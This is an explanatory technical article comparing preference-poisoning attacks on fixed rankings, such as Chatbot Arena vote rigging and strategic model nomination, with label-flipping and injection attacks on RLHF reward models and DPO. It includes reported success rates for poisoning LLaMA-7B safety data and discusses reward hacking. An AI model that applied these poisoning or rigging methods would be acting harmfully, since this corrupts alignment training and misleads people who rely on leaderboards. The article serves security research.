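# Attacker goals in preference poisoning: reward functions compared with fixed rankings

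## Ranking a fixed list and learning a reward function

Preference poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data in which people record which of two options they prefer. Shops and streaming services use such records to decide what to recommend, and public leaderboards use them to rank chatbots. AI companies use them to train language models, because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the ideal answer themselves. An attacker who adds false records can change the result. How much, and in what direction, depends on whether the records are used to rank a fixed list of items or to train a reward model, a learned function that scores any response to any prompt, including responses nobody has written yet.

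### From comparisons to scores

Ranking a fixed list and learning a reward function both use comparisons as data. Each comparison records which of two options somebody preferred. When the options are language model responses, the comparison also includes the prompt that both answer.

Most methods turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Each option has a score s, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their scores:

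P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring option has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance.

Fitting the model reverses this formula, working out scores from the record of wins. If A has beaten B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the score gap that makes that record most probable is ln(73/27), or 0.99. With more than two items, the fit chooses all the scores together to make the whole record as probable as possible. Two items that never met can still be compared through the opponents they share. Sorting by score then gives the item ranking. Each item has only one score to estimate, and there is usually plenty of data for it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton,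 2024) cites a chatbot leaderboard with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model. The minimum number of random comparisons needed to estimate N scores grows in proportion to N log N, which is about 630 for 130 items, ignoring constants.

Sparse data cause problems even without an attacker. An item that has won all of its comparisons has no finite best-fitting score, because a higher score always makes its record more probable. A single loss, whether genuine or planted by an attacker, can make the best-fitting score finite. Statisticians usually prevent infinite scores by penalizing extreme ones.

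Some datasets contain rankings of k responses instead of pairs. The Plackett–Luce model fits these rankings in the same way that Bradley–Terry fits pairs. It extends Bradley–Terry by choosing a winner from the whole set, then another from the remaining responses, and so on.

### Scoring responses nobody has written

Fitting a separate score to each item doesn't work when the items are pieces of text. Sun and colleagues point out that each response in typical training data appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons, far fewer than the minimum needed to estimate the scores. Worse, a score fitted to one response can't be used to score a new one.

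The remedy is to compute the score from features of the text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the simplest version:

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, φ(x, y) is a list of numbers, or features, that a language model computes from both (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and w is a list of weights. The Bradley–Terry formula is the same, with r in place of s. Fitting w is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. In practice, developers usually train the language model too, so the features change during fitting.

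According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs of responses.

Item ranking is a special case of this set-up. If each item's feature list has a 1 in its own slot and zeros elsewhere, w is the list of item scores. False comparisons between A and B then move the scores of A and B, and move other items only through the comparisons that link them, so the damage is limited to items on the list. When responses share features, which is what lets a reward model judge new text, the damage can also reach new responses. Suppose false comparisons lower the weight on some feature by 0.2. For every response that exceeds its rival by one unit on that feature, the margin (its reward minus the rival's,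 for the same prompt) then falls by 0.2, whatever the prompt, and even if neither response existed at the time of the attack.

### What the comparisons leave open

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 predict the same outcomes as 102, 101 and 100. The scores are therefore determined up to a single added constant, as long as the comparisons connect all the items. If the list splits into two groups with no comparisons between them, each group has its own constant, and the data do not determine how items in one group rank against items in the other.

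Comparisons leave much more undetermined in a reward model than in a fixed list. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that r(x, y) and r(x, y) + f(x) give the same preference probabilities for any function f of the prompt. Both responses answer the same prompt, so f(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. As with the split list, if no comparisons cross from one prompt to another, each prompt's rewards can be shifted by a separate constant. Comparisons across prompts, which Sun and colleagues favour, would fix these constants relative to one another, but few datasets contain them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI chose the constant by convention, shifting the rewards so that answers written by its labelers averaged zero.

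An attacker can therefore only have an effect by changing the margins between items, or between answers to the same prompt. Raising one item's score by 1 is the same attack as lowering all the others by 1, and raising the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount has no effect. A reward of 7 for a response to one prompt and 5 for a response to another also doesn't mean that the first response is better.

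### From reward to behaviour

A ranking is usually the end product, which people read or a shop uses to choose what to display. A reward model is an intermediate step that developers use to train a policy, the language model that produces the responses, to score highly under the reward model. An attack on a reward model therefore changes a function that developers will later optimise, whereas an attack on a ranking changes a finite list.

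In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy π generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps π close to a reference policy π₀, normally the same language model before this stage. Training aims to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. The exact solution makes π(y | x) proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). The odds of one response over another are thus the reference odds multiplied by e^(margin/β).

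That exponential can greatly amplify the effect of poisoning. Suppose poisoning raises a margin by 1. In a ranking, an item that had even odds against a rival would then have a 73% chance of beating it, and may move up a few places. In the optimal policy, the same shift multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response by about 7 when β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Real training falls short of this optimum. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates the policy in small steps using sampled responses, so an inflated reward has little effect on a response that the policy almost never samples.

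Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without further training the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this becomes equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL constraint as N grows.

Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both search for high scores, and some scores are high only because the reward model is wrong. This leads to over-optimisation, or reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes quality in best-of-N sampling as first rising with N and then falling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had already measured over-optimisation in both methods, using a fixed "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. In those early experiments, the KL penalty did not measurably improve the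 gold score reached at a given distance from the starting policy.

Adding honest data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, trained much smaller reward models on them, and optimised against those models. The real gain grew roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the KL budget, whichever was smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%, and a KL budget larger than the data support risks over-optimisation. None of these experiments included an attacker. The errors came from limited data and nobody chose where they occurred, yet optimisation still exploited them, whereas an attacker tries to choose where they occur.

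Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They turned the exact solution around to express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

The last term is a function of the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry formula, and developers fit the policy itself to the comparisons. The loss for a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂ is

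−log σ( β · [ log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)) ] )

DPO is simpler to run, but it has no separate reward model to test before training the policy, so false comparisons affect the policy directly. DPO is also prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the scaling law earlier fitted to RLHF also described DPO and similar methods.

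### What an attacker can and cannot change

Poisoning means altering training data so that whatever the victim learns from it serves the attacker. An attacker can poison comparisons in two main ways. A label flip reverses which option is marked as preferred and leaves both options unchanged. An injected comparison is a new record, and if the options are text, the attacker chooses that text. The poison rate is the share of comparisons that the attacker has changed or added.

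Flipping a comparison changes the fitted gap more than injecting one. In the 100 comparisons where A won 73 times, the fitted gap is 0.99. Flipping ten of A's wins changes the record to 63 to 37 and reduces the gap to 0.53. Injecting ten new wins for B changes the record to 73 to 37 and reduces the gap only to 0.68. A flip removes a true win from A and adds a false one for B, whereas an injection only adds the false win, so experiments that report the same poison rate for flips and injections have not tested equally strong attacks.

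Flipping labels requires the least access. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can flip at most B labels but cannot change the options, because whoever runs the survey normally picks those in advance. Such an attacker might create fake accounts, infect users' devices, take annotation work or bribe annotators. Each method takes resources, which keeps B small. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) considers the malicious annotator "arguably the most realistic scenario" and treats attackers who replace or inject text as stronger.

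Individual flips are also hard to spot. A preference has no correct answer to check it against, and Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably pick out the false ones. Labelers also often disagree without any tampering. The InstructGPT labelers, who had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In Wu and colleagues' threat model, the best-informed attacker knows the whole dataset and the architecture of the reward model, while the least-informed knows only part of the data. Even the best-informed attacker does not know the random starting point of training, and no data poisoner controls the fitting procedure, the reference policy or β. The attacker has to choose data by predicting what model the victim will fit to it, which makes the attack a two-level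 problem.

The pairs in the data also limit what an attacker can achieve by flipping labels. When the number of comparisons between each pair of items is fixed, the fitted scores in a ranking depend only on how many comparisons each item wins. Similarly, the weights of a reward model with fixed features depend on the labels only through the summed features of the preferred responses minus those of the rejected ones. Many different sets of flips produce the same difference and therefore the same reward model, and Kusaka and colleagues use this to find sets with fewer flips. But if the two responses in every pair have the same value for a feature, flipping labels cannot change that feature's weight.

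An attacker who can inject comparisons into a reward model's training data is not limited to the feature differences already there, because the new text can add others. The attacker can also put a trigger in the prompt, a pattern meant to change the preferences only where it appears. In a ranking of a fixed list, an injected comparison can only be between two items already on the list.

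## What attackers want from a ranking of fixed items

An attacker can change only the order of the items in a ranking of a fixed list. A shop that wants to spoil a rival's recommendations has an ordering goal. Any wrong order can satisfy the shop, but the more products are misplaced, the better. A company that sells one of the products has a promotion goal, which is to put that product first regardless of how the rest are ordered.

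### Making the whole order wrong

The standard definition of the ordering goal comes from Ma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attack against Estimating from Pairwise Comparisons*. It involves three sets of scores: the items' true qualities θ*, the scores θ̂ that the ranker fits to the original comparisons, and the scores θ̄ that the ranker fits to the poisoned ones. The attack succeeds if

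d(π(θ*), π(θ̂)) ≤ d(π(θ*), π(θ̄))

where π(θ) is the list sorted by the scores θ, and d measures how far apart two lists are. The poisoned ranking must therefore lie at least as far from the true one as the clean estimate does. The clean estimate is the benchmark because honest votes are noisy and produce some mistakes without any help. Read strictly, the inequality also holds for an attack that changes nothing, so what matters in practice is how much the distance grows.

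Kendall's tau, the usual measure for comparing two lists, is the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical lists and −1 when one list reverses the other, so an attacker with an ordering goal wants it low.

Ma and colleagues describe the data as a table of vote counts w, with one count for "i beat j" and another for "j beat i". Adding, deleting and flipping votes then all amount to raising or lowering counts. The attacker can change only a limited number of votes in total, and only a few on any one count, to avoid drawing attention. The ranker in their set-up uses least squares in place of the Bradley–Terry model and picks the scores that minimise

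ℓ(θ; w) = the sum, over all pairs, of w(i beat j) · (1 − θ(i) + θ(j))²

up to a constant factor. An attacker who doesn't know the true qualities cannot calculate d, so the attacker maximises the ranker's loss ℓ instead.

How the attacker does this depends on what the attacker knows. The better-informed attacker knows the votes, the ranking method and the scores θ̂ that the ranker got from the clean votes. Ma and colleagues present this as a leader–follower game, in which the attacker moves first and anticipates the ranker's response:

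choose w to maximise ℓ(θ̂; w), where θ̂ minimises ℓ(θ; w₀)

and w₀ is the table of original votes. The formula contains less foresight than the description suggests. Because θ̂ comes from the clean votes, the attacker is looking for votes that contradict the existing ranking as strongly as possible, and the ranker refits the scores only afterwards. An attacker with full foresight would use the scores that the ranker is going to fit to the poisoned votes.

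The less-informed attacker knows the votes and the method but not θ̂. In this case, the two sides move at the same time in a min-max problem, where the ranker picks θ to minimize the loss and the attacker picks w to maximize it.

Both attacks did great damage in simulations with 10 to 100 items and error-free votes. Adding and deleting 5% of the votes at random left Kendall's tau between 0.94 and 0.97, but the less-informed attack completely reversed the list of 10 items and brought tau down to −0.9996 for 100 items. Extra knowledge did not reliably help the attacker. At one budget setting, the better-informed attack left the 100-item ranking as accurate as it was with clean data, perhaps because votes that contradict the old ranking don't always do the most damage once the ranker refits. The budgets in these simulations limit how far the distribution of votes may shift, so they can't be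 converted into a poison rate.

### Putting one item first

A year later, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, turned to attackers who want a particular winner. If i₀ is the chosen item, the attack succeeds when the final ranking belongs to the set

{ π : π(1) = i₀ }

which contains every ranking with i₀ in first place. For a list of 100 items there are 99! such rankings, and the attacker is equally happy with all of them. Searching directly for votes that lead into this set is an integer optimisation problem, which is hard to solve, so Ma and colleagues restate the goal in terms of scores:

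θ(i) ≤ θ(i₀) for every other item i

This replaces one condition on the order with 99 simple inequalities, which the attacker can combine with the equations that the ranker solves. A tie for first place also satisfies the inequalities.

The paper proves that an attacker who can alter all the votes can make two common methods, HodgeRank and RankCentrality, produce the target ranking. HodgeRank uses the least-squares fit described above. RankCentrality models a walker who keeps moving from losers to winners, and scores each item by how often the walker visits it. The proposed attacks can also work when the attacker can reach only part of the data, or sees the final order but not the scores.

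In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) criticise their own earlier work for letting the attacker alter all the votes, since nobody can change the result of a finished match. They keep the same inequalities as the goal but allow the attacker only to insert new comparisons while the data are still coming in. Attackers of public leaderboards are in much the same position, because anyone can vote but nobody outside the company can edit old votes.

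### Why one measure will not do for both goals

Suppose a ranking of 100 items is correct, and an attacker promotes item 50 to first place, the highest place possible. This reverses only 49 of the 4,950 pairs, those between item 50 and the items it overtook, so Kendall's tau falls from 1 to about 0.98. The random changes in the 100-item simulation lowered tau further, to 0.95.

Ma and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that Kendall's tau does not account for the special importance of the top places, and they report other measures beside it. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position at which the truly best item ends up. Precision at K is the share of the true top K items that remain in the top K. They also use average precision and normalized discounted cumulative gain, which give more weight to places nearer the top. The table below shows three of the measures for different changes to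 a correct ranking of 100 items.

| Change | Kendall's tau | Reciprocal rank | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 50 moves to first place | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Items 1 and 2 swap places | 0.9996 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Item 1 stays first and the other 99 reverse | −0.96 | 1 | 0.1 |

The 2021 simulations produced a result close to the last row. In a list of 20 items, the better-informed attack at its largest budget reversed 162 of the 190 pairs, for a tau of −0.71, but the truly best item was still first. An attacker with an ordering goal would have almost completely succeeded, while a rival hoping to take first place would have gained nothing.

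Reciprocal rank also doesn't show how far the new leader rose. The former leader's score is 0.5 whether the item that replaced it came from second place or from fiftieth. Studies of promotion therefore usually report how many places the chosen item gained, or whether it reached the top k.

### Rigging votes on chatbot leaderboards

The best-known target for promotion today is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous language models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes the ranking, which customers and investors follow.

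To promote a target model on Chatbot Arena, an attacker can rig every vote, including those between two other models. For each comparison, the attacker picks the outcome that most increases the target's score relative to the model one place above it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose this method in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* because voting only when the target appears wastes most of the attacker's effort. The site has more than 190 models, so only about 1% of comparisons include any given one.

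They tested this on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Adding 20,000 rigged votes, a little over 1% of the total, raised the target by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 places when the attacker rigged only the target's own comparisons. When the target never appeared in the new comparisons, it still rose by 5 or 6 places. In these tests the attacker knew which models were answering. In a harder test with 25 models, a classifier had to identify the models from their answers, and the average gains were 3 to 5 places.

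### Why votes on other pairs help the target

In the simplest case, model A has played only one opponent, C, so the data fix the gap between their scores. Anything that raises C's score, including a win over a third model, raises A's by the same amount.

When every model has met every other, the explanation runs through the Borda count, an old voting rule. Each voter ranks all the candidates, each candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it, and the highest total wins. At the best Bradley–Terry fit, the number of wins each item has equals the number that the model predicts for it:

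wins of i = the sum, over opponents j, of n(i, j) · σ(s(i) − s(j))

where n(i, j) is how often i and j met. If all pairs met equally often, the right-hand side is the same increasing function of s(i) for every item, so the item with more wins always has the higher score. Sorting by Bradley–Terry score is then the same as sorting by total wins, and a Borda total is just a count of pairwise wins.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) takes the link to the Borda count from earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues and concludes that leaderboards can be expected to share the Borda count's known weaknesses. A real leaderboard compares some pairs much more often than others, so it matches the Borda count only approximately.

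To see the weakness, suppose three models, A, B and C, meet 100 times per pair. B beats A 52 times, and A and B each beat C 70 times. B is first with 122 wins, followed by A with 118 and C with 60. An attacker who favours A then flips five of B's wins over C. B drops to 117 wins, C rises to 65, and A is first with 118, even though B still beats it 52 times out of 100. If the attacker can only add votes, six new wins for C over B are enough. C also gains from the false votes, but it is too far behind to threaten A.

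### Adding models and choosing prompts

Fleisig and colleagues tested three ways of exploiting the Borda link on a public set of just over 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. Strategic voting means casting false votes, on any pair, that favour the target. Strategic nomination means entering extra copies of a model that the target beats more often than its rivals do. If the target A beats C in 80 of 100 comparisons and its rival B beats C in 70, each new copy of C gives A ten more wins than B. Strategic prompting means asking questions that suit the target, for instance in a language it handles unusually well, and then voting honestly.

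The simulated attacker could add up to 10,000 votes or prompts, about 10% of the data, or up to ten copies of a model.

| Strategy | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| Voting, choosing the most helpful outcome each time | 20 places |
| Voting by a quicker rule of thumb | 15 places |
| Nomination | 15 places |
| Prompting | 15 places |
| Nomination followed by prompting | 45 places |

These are the best results for any model, and most models moved less. Strategic voting with the slower method lifted 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places. Nomination typically raised a model by one to seven places. The 45-place jump came from combining nomination with prompting, without any false votes, and only nine models rose by more than ten places that way. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

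The number of false votes needed to move a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to its size. When Fleisig and colleagues varied the dataset from a quarter of its original size to double, rigging the same share of votes produced about the same gain. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes. If the pattern holds at that size, an attacker would need about 500,000 false votes to match the 10% in the experiments. The voting results also assume that the attacker can tell which anonymous models are answering, and nobody tried the attacks on the live site, which has bot detection and other safeguards.

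Nomination and prompting are borderline cases of poisoning, because every vote can be sincere. Nomination also violates the assumption that the list is fixed, because the attacker's main move is to add items to it.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can gain by entering its own model twice, even if every voter is honest and behaves exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The copies get different votes by chance, and the company benefits from whichever does better. Suppose two rival companies have equally good models, well ahead of everyone else. Each has a one in two chance of being first. If one company enters a second copy, it owns two of three equal contenders, and its chance rises to two in three. With unlimited votes the advantage would disappear, because chance would no longer affect the ranking.

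Hays and colleagues also define the promotion goal more broadly than taking a single first place. Companies routinely enter models that have no chance of leading the overall table, and Hays and colleagues explain this by giving each company a set of leaderboards it cares about, such as those for open-weight models or cheap models. Each leaderboard L has a weight ν(L), and the weights sum to 1. The company's payoff is the total weight of the leaderboards on which any of its models comes first.

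### How close together the top places are

The number of places a model gains depends heavily on how crowded the ranking is. Hays and colleagues report that the first-ranked model on Arena beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. In Bradley–Terry terms, that is a gap of ln(58/42), or 0.32, spread over nineteen places. An increase in score that would move a model past a dozen rivals in such a cluster might not move it at all where the gaps are wide. Fleisig and colleagues found that, for both voting and nomination, the best predictor of a model's gain was the number of models with scores just above its own. It is therefore hard to tell whether an attack that gains twenty places on one leaderboard is stronger than one that gains ten on another without also knowing the changes in score.

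In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured how fragile the top places on a leaderboard are, without assuming an attacker. They call a leaderboard top-k robust at level α if the same models stay in the top k no matter which share α of the votes is removed. Testing every subset would take far too long, so they estimate each vote's influence, remove the most influential votes and refit the ranking model. The refit confirms every failure of robustness they report, but the method can miss others.

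Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the leader of Chatbot Arena, and removing 3 changed the membership of the top five. Both votes that decided first place were upsets, in which a version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets matter most because, in the Bradley–Terry fit, a result pulls on the scores in proportion to how unlikely it was under the fitted scores. A defeat for a model with a 95% chance of winning pulls 1.9 times as hard as a defeat in an even match.

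Swapping the top two models reverses only one pair, so it barely changes Kendall's tau, but it can be all that a company with a promotion goal wants. The figure of two votes is a worst case because it depends on removing exactly the right records from data already collected, while a voter on a public leaderboard can only add new ones. The number of votes needed also varies a great deal between datasets. On MT-bench, where expert annotators judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the leader.

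## Promoting chosen outcomes under a learned reward model

An attacker who wants a reward model to favour one particular response is promoting a single outcome, like a company that wants first place on a leaderboard. The company knows which models it has to beat, but most of the responses that will compete with the attacker's choice don't exist yet. The attacker therefore needs a new definition of ranking above the others.

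### The distribution of rivals

Wu and colleagues define the promotion goal as a probability. Let c be the target outcome, which for a language model is a prompt together with a response, and let r be the reward model that the victim fits after the attacker has flipped at most B labels. The attacker chooses the flips that maximise

F = the chance that r(c) ≥ r(z), for a random rival z from P

where P is a probability distribution over the outcomes that the reward model will have to score. An attacker with several targets adds up their chances. Demotion is the mirror image, with the attacker trying to make c lose to as many rivals as possible.

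Ranking first among 100 items requires 99 inequalities, one for each rival. Under a reward model, c would have to outscore every possible text, and some odd string will almost always score higher. If rivals are weighted by P, c only has to outscore most of the likely ones. A fixed list is the special case in which P gives every item the same weight. Moving item 50 of 100 into first place then raises F from 0.51 to 1, if the item's tie with itself counts, but changes Kendall's tau by only about 0.02.

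F counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, although policy training responds exponentially to the margin. F also depends on the choice of P, which matters a great deal for language models because the definition doesn't require z to answer the same prompt as c. Only margins between responses to the same prompt affect the policy, so an attack could raise F without changing the policy's behaviour by raising the reward of every response to c's prompt by the same amount. An attacker who cares about behaviour needs a P that contains only other responses to that prompt, preferably ones the policy is likely to produce, though training changes which ones those are.

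### How many rivals the attacker needs to see

The attacker can't calculate F exactly, but can take N sample rivals and count how many of them c outscores:

F̂ = (1/N) · the number of sampled rivals zᵢ with r(c) ≥ r(zᵢ)

The danger is that the attacker picks the flips that work best against this particular sample, and they then do worse against new rivals. A classifier that has memorised its training data fails in the same way, and Wu and colleagues use the likeness in their proof. Each reward function divides outcomes into those that c beats and those that it doesn't, so it acts as a classifier, and the best attack is the one that puts the most outcomes in the first group. A standard theorem from learning theory then gives a sample size at which the attack that does best on the sample comes within ε of the best possible attack, with probability at least 1 − γ:

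N > (64/ε²) · (2(d + 1) · ln(12/ε) + ln(4/γ))

Here d is the dimension of the space of reward functions, which for a linear reward model is the number of features. The two-level structure of the problem does not increase N, because the victim still learns a reward function from that space, whichever labels are flipped.

With 20 features, coming within 10 percentage points of the best attack with 95% confidence takes about 1.3 million rivals, and with the 4,096 features of LLaMA-7B it takes about 250 million. Wu and colleagues' recommendation data had 4,500 training comparisons, so at most 9,000 different outcomes. The formula gives a number that is guaranteed to be enough, but their attacks worked with far fewer. It is mainly useful for showing that the requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, d, rather than much faster.

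The theorem also assumes that the sampled rivals come from P, that the attacker finds the best flips for the sample, and that d is finite. d is finite for linear reward models with fixed features, but the functions that a neural network can represent do not form a vector space, since the sum of two of them is usually a function that the same network cannot represent. Most of the reward models in the experiments were neural networks.

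### Why attackers settle for approximations

Finding the best set of flips exactly is infeasible even for a modest budget, because there are more than 10²⁶⁴ ways to choose 90 labels out of 30,000. The usual gradient-based methods don't work on F̂ either. F̂ is a count, so it stays the same when the rewards shift slightly and jumps when c overtakes a rival, which means its slope is zero almost everywhere.

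Wu and colleagues get around this by letting labels take fractional values during the search and rounding them at the end. They also replace the count with the average margin:

U = r(c) − the average of r(zᵢ)

U has a useful slope, but it isn't quite the same goal. Suppose one attack gives c a margin of 1 over each of four rivals, and another gives it margins of 5, 5, 5 and −1. The second attack has a higher average margin, 3.5 against 1, but c beats only three of the four rivals.

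The search also has to estimate how each label affects the fitted model, which was impractical for LLaMA-7B because of its size. For that model, Wu and colleagues used only simple rules that favour comparisons resembling the target. In the other settings, these rules often matched the smoothed search and sometimes beat it. None of the methods is guaranteed to find the best attack, so a better attacker might do more damage than the experiments show.

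Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) showed in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that choosing which comparisons to flip stays hard even when the attacker knows exactly what each flip does. For a linear reward model, or a policy with fixed features trained by DPO, flipping a given comparison adds the same vector to the gradient of the training loss whatever the current weights. The attacker then needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to a required total. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly.

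In Yang and colleagues' version of the problem, the attacker specifies an entire target policy and looks for the fewest flips that bring the victim's policy close to it. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) sets the same goal for an attacker who adds comparisons. A complete policy assigns a probability to every response, so it leaves no rivals unspecified and P is unnecessary. However, the attacker must also specify behaviour on prompts of no interest, and may use flips to enforce it.

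### Results in four domains

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested their attacks on language model safety, simulated robots, Atari games and product recommendations, mostly allowing the attacker to change 1% to 10% of the labels. They made the task hard by promoting the outcome that the clean reward model scored lowest. A success rate of 50% therefore means that this outcome has risen from the bottom to about the middle of the ranking.

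| Reward model | Success of the best promotion attack |
|---|---|
| Language model safety (LLaMA-7B) | 100% with 0.3% of labels flipped |
| Product reviews, neural network | 60–70% with 1%, 100% with 5% |
| Product reviews, linear model | 100% only with 10% |
| Hopper (simulated robot) | over 60% with 5%, about 90% with 10% |
| Reacher and Walker2D (simulated robots) | just over 50% with 10% |
| Atari games | nearly 50% with 5% |

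Test accuracy fell only slightly in most cases. Demotion was somewhat easier than promotion for the simulated robots, and in Hopper it succeeded nearly every time with 1% of the labels poisoned.

The language model result is the most striking but also the least secure. Wu and colleagues ran every other experiment five times with freshly collected data, but the cost of training limited them to one run here, so it is unclear how much the result would vary. They also checked whether the poisoned reward model affected a policy trained on it. Without an attack, the policy picked a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time. Success rose to 93% with 1% of labels flipped, 93.5% with 3% and 99% with 5%.

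This second test rules out an attack that merely raised the rewards of all responses to the prompt together. It also shows that an attacker may need to add only a little reward. Going from below 1% to 93% multiplies the target's odds by more than 1,300, but by the formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.1, the target's reward margin over all its alternatives would have to rise by only about 0.7.

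A few annotators could falsify this many labels. Wu and colleagues point out that about 70 people annotated the safety data, so four of them could corrupt nearly 6% of it. One annotator with an equal share would label 1.4%, almost five times the 0.3% in the experiment. However, the experiment let the attacker choose the most useful labels from the whole dataset, while an annotator can only falsify the comparisons they are assigned.

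On the recommendation data, the attack needed twice the budget to reach 100% against the linear reward model as against the neural network, although the two models were almost equally accurate on clean test data, at 91.5% and 92.3%. This is probably because the neural network could fit every training comparison, whereas the linear model fitted only 92.3% of them. A flexible model can fit a few false labels near the target, but a linear model has to fit them with the same weights it uses for thousands of genuine labels.

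Kusaka and colleagues prove that giving a reward model more features can never reduce the amount of poisoned data an attack needs and may increase it. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' result, but the proof assumes that the features are fixed and that the attacker aims for one complete reward function. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the neural network learned its own features and the attacker cared about the score of a single outcome. When the features can change, Kusaka and colleagues' analysis allows for attacks that need much less poisoned data in the worst case.

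### Was the safety task really item ranking?

Wu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the safety data to repetition. They argue that because the prompts and responses are limited in number, the same or very similar outcomes appear in many comparisons, which makes flipping those labels highly effective. If identical responses did recur often, the reward model would be doing something close to item ranking, and the 0.3% figure might not carry over to more varied data.

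Individual responses don't appear to recur often in the safety data. Wu and colleagues cite *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) for this data, and that paper describes a release of about the same size, with 7,774 prompts, 30,207 responses and 30,144 comparisons for harmlessness. Each response therefore appears in two comparisons on average, far fewer than a model on a chatbot leaderboard. About three-quarters of the prompts have exactly three responses, so a typical response is compared only with the other two responses to the same prompt.

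The attack would be impossible if such data were used to rank the responses directly. Flipping both of a response's comparisons could lift it above the other responses to the same prompt, but with no comparisons between responses to different prompts, its position among the other 30,000 responses would be undetermined. The attack reached 100% against rivals from the whole dataset, so it must have worked through features that different responses share.

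The responses share many features. Alpaca-7B wrote all of them, they average 61 words, and the prompts are provocative questions covering 14 categories of harm. Ji and colleagues also required annotators to rank every harmless response above every harmful one, so one broad property decides many of the labels. The explanation based on repetition works better if each "item" is a cluster of similar responses. A cluster can appear in hundreds of comparisons even when each member appears in two, and it can gain new members, unlike an item on a list.

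Yang and colleagues' theory shows why similar comparisons help the attacker. Suppose each flip contributes a vector of length at most 1, and no two vectors have a cosine similarity above μ in absolute value. The combined length of K flips then cannot exceed

√(K + μ · K · (K − 1))

For 90 flips, the limit on the total is about 9.5 if the vectors point in unrelated directions (μ = 0), 64 if μ is 0.5, and 90 if they can all point the same way. An attack that needs a larger total is impossible, so varied comparisons can guarantee safety against a small budget. Similar comparisons remove that guarantee but don't ensure that an attack will succeed, because their common direction might not help the attacker reach the target.

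### When promoting one response promotes a kind

In a reward model with fixed features, promoting one response usually raises the reward of similar responses too. Suppose an attack moves the weights in the direction of the target's feature vector. A response whose feature vector has the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the target's gains 90% as much reward as the target, and an unrelated response gains nothing. Honest comparisons can keep a similar response from rising with the target only if they involve features that distinguish the two.

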